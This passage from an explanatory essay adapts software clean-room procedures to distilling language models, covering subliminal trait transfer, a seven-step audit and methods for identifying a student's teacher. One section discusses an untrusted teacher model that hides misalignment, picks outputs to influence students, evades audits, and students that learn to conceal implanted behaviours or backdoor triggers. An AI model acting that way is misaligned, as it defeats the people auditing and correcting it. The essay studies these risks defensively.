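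For this reason it makes little sense to ask whether a clean room proves that a student is safe. Cohen's definition of a clean room for copyright offers a better question, because it limits a risk instead of ruling it out. It compares the real model with one trained in the same way after the removal of a protected work and everything derived from it. The training method is "(κ, β)-clean" if the following holds for every user:

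if P(copying in the clean room) ≤ β, then P(copying with the real model) ≤ κ

Here β is the risk that the user would reproduce a protected work by accident if the model had not seen it, and κ is the limit on that risk with the real model. A similar definition for traits could compare a student with its control. But removing "everything derived from" a suspect teacher could be difficult when developers train on the outputs of models that learned from other models.

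Cohen also proves that one kind of training meets this definition. In differentially private training, the developer adds noise so that including or excluding any single example can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, in the simplest version. If no more than one example derives from any protected work, then

κ ≈ e^ε β N

where N is the number of protected works that the dataset draws on. With ε = 1, N = 1,000 and β at one in a billion, the risk of copying is at most about 2.7 in a million.

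This guarantee does not apply to distillation, because it depends on each protected work appearing in only one example. In distillation, every example comes from the teacher. With 10,000 examples, the factor becomes e^(10,000ε), and even a very strict ε of 0.01 gives e¹⁰⁰, which is no protection. A developer could make ε smaller by adding more noise. But the student also learns its skills from the combined effect of thousands of examples, so enough noise to hide the trait would probably hide the skills too.

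### A teacher that chooses its outputs

A sufficiently capable teacher might change its behaviour because it is being studied, which IBM's BIOS could not do when Phoenix studied it. Prasanna and colleagues call a model untrusted if it is so capable that its developers cannot rule out that it is strategically hiding misalignment. Such a teacher could choose the acceptable answers most likely to influence a student. A filter that catches accidental traces of a trait might be much worse at catching deliberate ones.

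Clean rooms have sometimes been used to guard against untrustworthy insiders. Altai's president excluded Arney from the rewrite rather than rely on his promise to leave out the copied code. This was enough because Arney's knowledge could reach the new programmers only if someone passed it on. But a developer who excludes an untrusted teacher model in the same way also loses the skills that made the model worth using.

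Prasanna and colleagues propose a strategy they call the distillation double bind, in which developers distil such a teacher into a weaker student that they trust. The strategy is meant to benefit developers whether or not the teacher's misalignment transfers. If it doesn't transfer, they get a more capable student that is still trustworthy. If it does, the student may be worse at hiding it, and tests on the student could expose the teacher's misalignment. A clean room is meant to prevent contamination, but in this second case developers use contamination as evidence.

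Their experiment with implanted behaviours gives some support to this second half. They showed another model three randomly chosen answers and asked it to describe any hidden behaviour, without telling it what to look for. Under the most direct questioning, it identified at least the general topic 78% of the time from the students' answers and 38% of the time from the teachers'. Students became more open about a few behaviours early in training, then less open. The researchers think these students learned the behaviour before they learned to conceal it. If so, it would be worth testing a student at several points during training.

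The experiment did not test a teacher that works against the procedure, because no existing test model reliably plans how to evade an audit. The double bind fails if the student inherits both the misalignment and enough ability to hide it. Successful distillation could make that more likely, because the skills that make a student useful may also help it recognise a test.

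## What would a clean-room procedure for models require?

No court, regulator or laboratory appears to have validated a clean-room procedure for language models. The seven-step procedure proposed here is based on software clean rooms and the experiments on subliminal learning. Researchers have tried several of its parts separately, but not the whole procedure.

Suppose a developer wants a small model to get better at repairing Python programs. A stronger model could teach it, but the developer does not fully trust that model and does not know which unwanted traits it might pass on.

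### Step 1: Record where both models came from

The developer first lists every model that has influenced the teacher, the student or the data, including models that wrote prompts or graded answers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B, a programming model that learned from prompts from OpenAI's o3-mini and answers by several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model. A record that named only the models that wrote the answers would leave out o3-mini.

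A model can influence a student that never trains on its text. The Frontier Model Forum describes a method in which a separate program learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student trains until the program can no longer distinguish them. The record should therefore give each model's role as well as its name.

This step takes little work when the developer generated the data itself, but it may rule out useful public datasets of unknown origin. It fails if the teacher's developer has concealed where the teacher's training data came from.

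### Step 2: Choose a student with independent weights

The student should be built on a different pretrained base model from the teacher's, because a student that shares the teacher's base has almost no protection against covert transfer. If possible, the base model's pretraining text should be public, so that the developer can search it for the teacher's outputs. This requirement may rule out the best available base model, since the teacher may use it.

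Model names don't reliably show whether two models are independent. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training a Qwen model on R1's answers, so a developer who paired it with a Qwen teacher could end up with two models from the same base. Even independence is only a partial safeguard, since some preferences have passed between model families through ordinary text.

### Step 3: Pass on the narrowest usable material

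The developer should begin with material that leaves the teacher the fewest choices. For program repair, this could be a set of broken programs with tests that a correct repair must pass. The student writes its own repairs and receives a reward when they pass, so it sees none of the teacher's code. Short answers that the developer can check, such as the number of the faulty line, should come next, and complete repairs and written explanations last.

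If a teacher chooses freely among N acceptable outputs, its choice can convey at most log₂ N bits. A choice among eight equally good variable names can convey three bits, and an answer with only one correct value conveys none. Identifying one animal out of sixteen takes only four bits, so a large dataset can carry a preference for one animal with very little freedom per example. The limit is a worst case, because a student will rarely learn everything its data could convey.

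Learning from tests is a form of reinforcement learning, which took about ten times as many GPU hours as distillation in Alibaba's comparison. Tests also cannot measure everything a developer might want, such as whether a repair is easy to read.

Narrow material can still carry a trait if the teacher selects it. Aden-Ali and colleagues transferred traits only by choosing which examples to keep from an ordinary dataset. The developer should therefore pick the broken programs at random or by a fixed rule. Someone should also delete any test that the task does not require, such as one that requires particular wording in an error message. Needless requirements could carry the teacher's habits, much as needless instructions in Atari's program suggested that Atari had copied Nintendo's.

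### Step 4: Rewrite what remains with a trusted model

Some of the teacher's explanations may be too useful to leave out. A trusted model can rewrite them. The student's base model is a natural choice because its wording does not introduce a third model's traits. In Prasanna and colleagues' experiment, paraphrasing in chunks removed most of the animal preference and reduced accuracy slightly.

In a stricter version, one copy of the trusted model would read the teacher's explanation and list the facts in it. A reviewer would check the list, and a second copy of the model would write a new explanation from the list alone. This is closer to what Phoenix did with IBM's BIOS, but it would probably lose more of the skill.

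The developer needs the teacher only if it is better than the models the developer trusts, so a trusted rewriter may be too weak to follow the teacher's reasoning. Running the tests from the previous step would catch errors in rewritten code, but not in rewritten explanations. The rewriter may also keep so much of the original wording that the trait survives.

### Step 5: Train control students

The developer then trains control students on data from a different teacher, keeping the base model, prompts, filters, rewriting and training settings the same. Like the microcode that Gary Davidian wrote for NEC, a control student shows what the task alone produces. If both groups of students write overconfident explanations, for instance, the task or the training method is probably responsible.

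Finding a suitable control teacher is difficult. Researchers can create one by removing the system prompt that makes a teacher express love for animals, but a developer who does not know the trait does not know what to remove. An earlier version of the same teacher would work if the developer suspects only its later training. Otherwise the developer needs an unrelated model of similar ability, or answers written by people, which are expensive.

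The comparison fails if the control teacher has the same trait, perhaps because both teachers learned from the same third model. Both groups of students would then acquire the trait, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the task caused it. Using two unrelated control teachers would make this error less likely.

The procedure needs more than one student per teacher, because results depend on chance. A seed is a number that fixes a model's random choices. The data-generation seed determines which examples the teacher produces, and a separate training seed fixes the random choices made while the student learns. Nief and colleagues found that most of the variation in their results came from the data-generation seed. Ten students trained on one dataset would therefore tend to agree and could all be misleading, so each student needs a freshly generated dataset.

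Suppose the developer trains n students of the suspect teacher and n control students. If the teachers do not differ, the chance that all the suspect teacher's students show more of a behaviour than every control student is

1 / C(2n, n)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n students out of 2n. This is 1 in 20 for three students of each kind and 1 in 252 for five. Egan and colleagues used five seeds in their experiments on animal preferences, and Nief and colleagues normally used six for data generation.

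Small models require little compute. Nief and colleagues needed just under an hour on a single GPU to generate a dataset, fine-tune a student and test it, so ten students would take about ten hours. Few developers could afford to train a very large model ten times. The rest would have to run trials with smaller models or shorter training, and a trait that does not appear in those trials might still appear in the full run.

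### Step 6: Test both groups

The developer should write the test questions and the rules for counting answers before seeing any results. The person who judges the answers should not know which teacher each student had.

The rule for counting which answers show an inherited trait needs to be chosen carefully. Nief and colleagues counted how often a student model's answer contained the name of the teacher's favorite animal, but students of teachers that favored wolves often named the wolverine, and students of teachers that favored dragonflies often named bees. A strict rule misses these answers, but a looser one may also count answers unrelated to the teacher.

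The system prompt matters as much as the question. When Nief and colleagues replaced "Qwen" with "Claude" in the prompt they used for both training and testing, the highest rate at which students named wolves rose from 50.4% to 75.8%, but the highest rate for cats fell from 39.0% to 2.6%. With a prompt of meaningless sentences, the highest rate was 46.2% for eagles and only 10.8% for wolves. Since no single prompt reliably reveals the most, the developer should test with the training prompt, the prompt planned for release, an empty prompt and several others.

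Suppose that a student gives 300 independent answers and none shows the trait. The true rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a result this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If none of about 300 test answers from the student shows the trait, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the student shows it in at most about 1% of its answers to similar prompts. The bound is roughly 3/n for n answers, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers, all without the trait.

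The calculation depends on what counts as an independent trial. Nief and colleagues asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. If none of the 5,000 answers showed a trait, the formula would give a bound of 0.06%. But if a student always answered a given question the same way, the test would amount to only 50 trials.

| Trials in which the trait never appeared | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 300 independent answers | 1.0% of answers |
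| 5,000 independent answers | 0.06% of answers |
| 50 questions, if repeated answers always agree | 5.8% of questions |
| 5 separately generated datasets | 45% of datasets |
| 59 separately generated datasets | 5% of datasets |

A developer who will release the same student it tested mainly needs the rows for answers, which concern how that student behaves. If the developer plans to generate new data and train again, it needs the rows for datasets, which concern how often the teacher's data passes on the trait. Five clean students are weak evidence that this is rare, since nearly half of all datasets could still be contaminated.

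None of these bounds applies to a trigger that the testers did not try. If a backdoor responds to a phrase that occurs in one prompt out of 10,000, a test with 300 ordinary prompts has a 97% chance of missing it. If the trigger is a long random string, no realistic number of ordinary prompts will contain it.

Many traits occur at a low rate without any inheritance, so the developer must compare rates rather than check that the rate is zero. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 2,300 independent answers from each group being compared.

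Egan and colleagues' method for revealing an unknown trait could help the developer decide what to test for, but it would need datasets for varied tasks, not only program repair. Egan and colleagues have so far tried it only on one Qwen model with rank-8 LoRA.

### Step 7: Keep the records

The developer should keep the exact versions of the models, the prompts, the seeds, the rejected examples, the rewriting instructions and the test results. The records should cover every student, including those that failed. If half of a teacher's datasets pass on a trait, a developer who trains five students, each on a different dataset, has a 97% chance of getting at least one that seems clean, and could present that student as proof that the procedure worked.

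A developer can make later changes to its records detectable by giving an outsider a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes. An auditor can then check that the records are the same as when the hashes were made, but not that they were accurate to begin with. The developer may also be unwilling to show auditors records that reveal how it trains its models. If the teacher model is available only through another company's online service, that company may change or withdraw it, and nobody can then generate the data again.

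### Undisclosed teachers and the 2026 accusations

Even a developer with perfect records depends on what other companies disclose about their models. In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of covertly extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*). According to the agencies, the companies bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from.

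China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the specific reports but attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

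The commerce ministry also pointed out that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. NVIDIA, for example, names DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.AI's GLM models in its documents as teachers of Nemotron 3 Ultra. Suppose the agencies are right and MiniMax used Claude's outputs to train the model that NVIDIA used as a teacher. One of Claude's traits could then have reached NVIDIA's student through a teacher whose record does not mention Claude. A developer who chose a student unrelated to MiniMax's model would not have known to check that it was also unrelated to Claude.

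The agencies' advice to American companies could make undisclosed teachers a bigger problem. They recommend subtly altering the responses sent to suspected distillers to make distillation less rewarding. If altered responses entered a model's training data, other models later trained on its outputs could inherit the effects, even if their developers had done nothing wrong. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had already argued in April 2026 that developers who rely on covert distillation should have little confidence in the integrity and reliability of their models.

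Some details of the accusations are doubtful. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so neither can have helped train the original R1. They might have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

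The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers had already objected that American claims about Kimi K3 lacked evidence. Companies usually detect distillation from account details and network addresses. Outsiders cannot inspect these, so they need a way to identify a teacher from the student itself.

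### Identifying a teacher from its student

A simple test would check which candidate teacher's text the student finds easiest to predict. This works badly, because some models write text that any model can predict. Rawat and colleagues instead measure how much the student has improved on an earlier version of itself, the reference model:

score = reference model's loss − student's loss

The loss measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Suppose the loss on text from candidate teacher A falls from 1.2 in the reference model to 1.0 in the student, while the loss on text from candidate teacher B falls from 0.60 to 0.55. The student predicts B's text better, but it improves more on A's (0.20 against 0.05), so A is more likely to be its teacher.

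Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students from three teachers and kept the 19 that had improved on their base models. They identified the right teacher for all 19. In one set of trials, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. Using the same method, they also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven publicly released models that had learned from it.

Deciding whether any of the candidates had taught a model was harder. A threshold that was right in 85.5% of cases for the researchers' own students was right in only 53.6% for the released models, about as often as guessing. Refitting the threshold on the other released models raised accuracy to 92.9%, but these models all had the same teacher. The method also assumes that each student had at most one teacher, which is no longer typical.

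Identification failed completely when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. This is a serious limitation for the 2026 accusations, because American companies usually hide their models' full reasoning. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, also tested R1 itself and found OpenAI's o1 near the top of the list of possible teachers. They describe such results as preliminary.

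An outsider may also lack the right reference model. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, tested twelve models that other groups had made by further training two of R1's students. On mathematics problems, Rawat and colleagues' method traced all twelve to R1 with a reference model from before the distillation, but only three with one from afterwards.

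Jang and colleagues' own method, SCOUT, needs only text. It replaces each word with its part of speech, so "the answer is seven" becomes determiner, noun, verb, number. It then counts sequences of three to five such labels and compares the student's counts with each candidate's average. Some candidates write in a typical style that resembles everyone's, so SCOUT corrects for this:

Z = (student's distance from candidate − other candidates' average distance from it) / spread of those distances

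If other models are on average 0.60 away from a candidate, with a spread of 0.10, a student 0.45 away scores −1.5. The candidate with the lowest score is the most likely teacher.

SCOUT chose R1 for all twelve models, with both mathematics problems and ordinary conversation. This was easier than investigating an unknown model because R1 was always among the candidates and all twelve models descended from the same two students. In separate experiments, SCOUT identified the teacher of 18 of 19 new students trained on mathematics and 15 of another 19 trained on conversation. It selected no candidate when the researchers removed the true teacher from the list.

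A negative result is weaker evidence. Jang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning can make an earlier teacher impossible to recover, and warn that failing to detect a teacher does not show that nobody used one. Closely related candidates are also hard to tell apart. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces individual sentences of a student's reasoning and could identify the true teacher to some extent, but leaves separating the contributions of several teachers to future work. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a method that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's weights or the training data.

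These methods could also serve as a check within the clean-room procedure. If SCOUT can still identify the teacher after a trusted model has rewritten the teacher's explanations, some of the teacher's style remains. A trait might still pass without SCOUT detecting the teacher, because a preference for owls, for example, need not affect the order of nouns and verbs. Jang and colleagues have not yet tested how rewriting affects their method.

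### Watermarks, web text and disclosure laws

A teacher's owner can make identification easier by planting a watermark in advance. The watermark makes the model slightly more likely to use a secret set of words, called green tokens, and the owner later checks whether a text contains more of them than expected by chance. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested such a watermark in mixture-of-experts models, in which only some parts of the network process each token. The detector recognised 79.2% of texts by students of one watermarked teacher and 81.1% by students of another.

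The detector's threshold should have flagged 1% of unmarked texts, but it flagged 1.4% and 1.3% of texts by control students, whose teachers had no watermark. Because of this small difference, the researchers recommended using control students in this kind of audit too.

A watermark that survives distillation is itself a covert trait, since the student has picked up a hidden preference from its teacher. Rewriting the teacher's text with another model would probably weaken both the watermark and an unwanted trait. A developer that cleans its data thoroughly may therefore destroy evidence of the data's origin and have to rely on its own records. Rawat and colleagues also cite work showing that later training can weaken or remove watermarks.

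Some models learn from a teacher that nobody chose, because people publish model-written text on the web and developers collect it for pretraining. Identification methods might then detect a real influence without showing that anyone distilled the model deliberately. This also complicates research. Rawat and colleagues included Qwen models in their experiments but acknowledge that they could not easily rule out earlier distillation.

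Disclosure laws cover part of the problem. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template has them list any models on the market that generated synthetic data they made or commissioned. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to say whether they used synthetic data, but not which model generated it. Neither law appears to require developers to trace which other models' outputs were used to train the model that generated their data. A company that secretly used a competitor's model would also have a strong reason to omit it from the summary.
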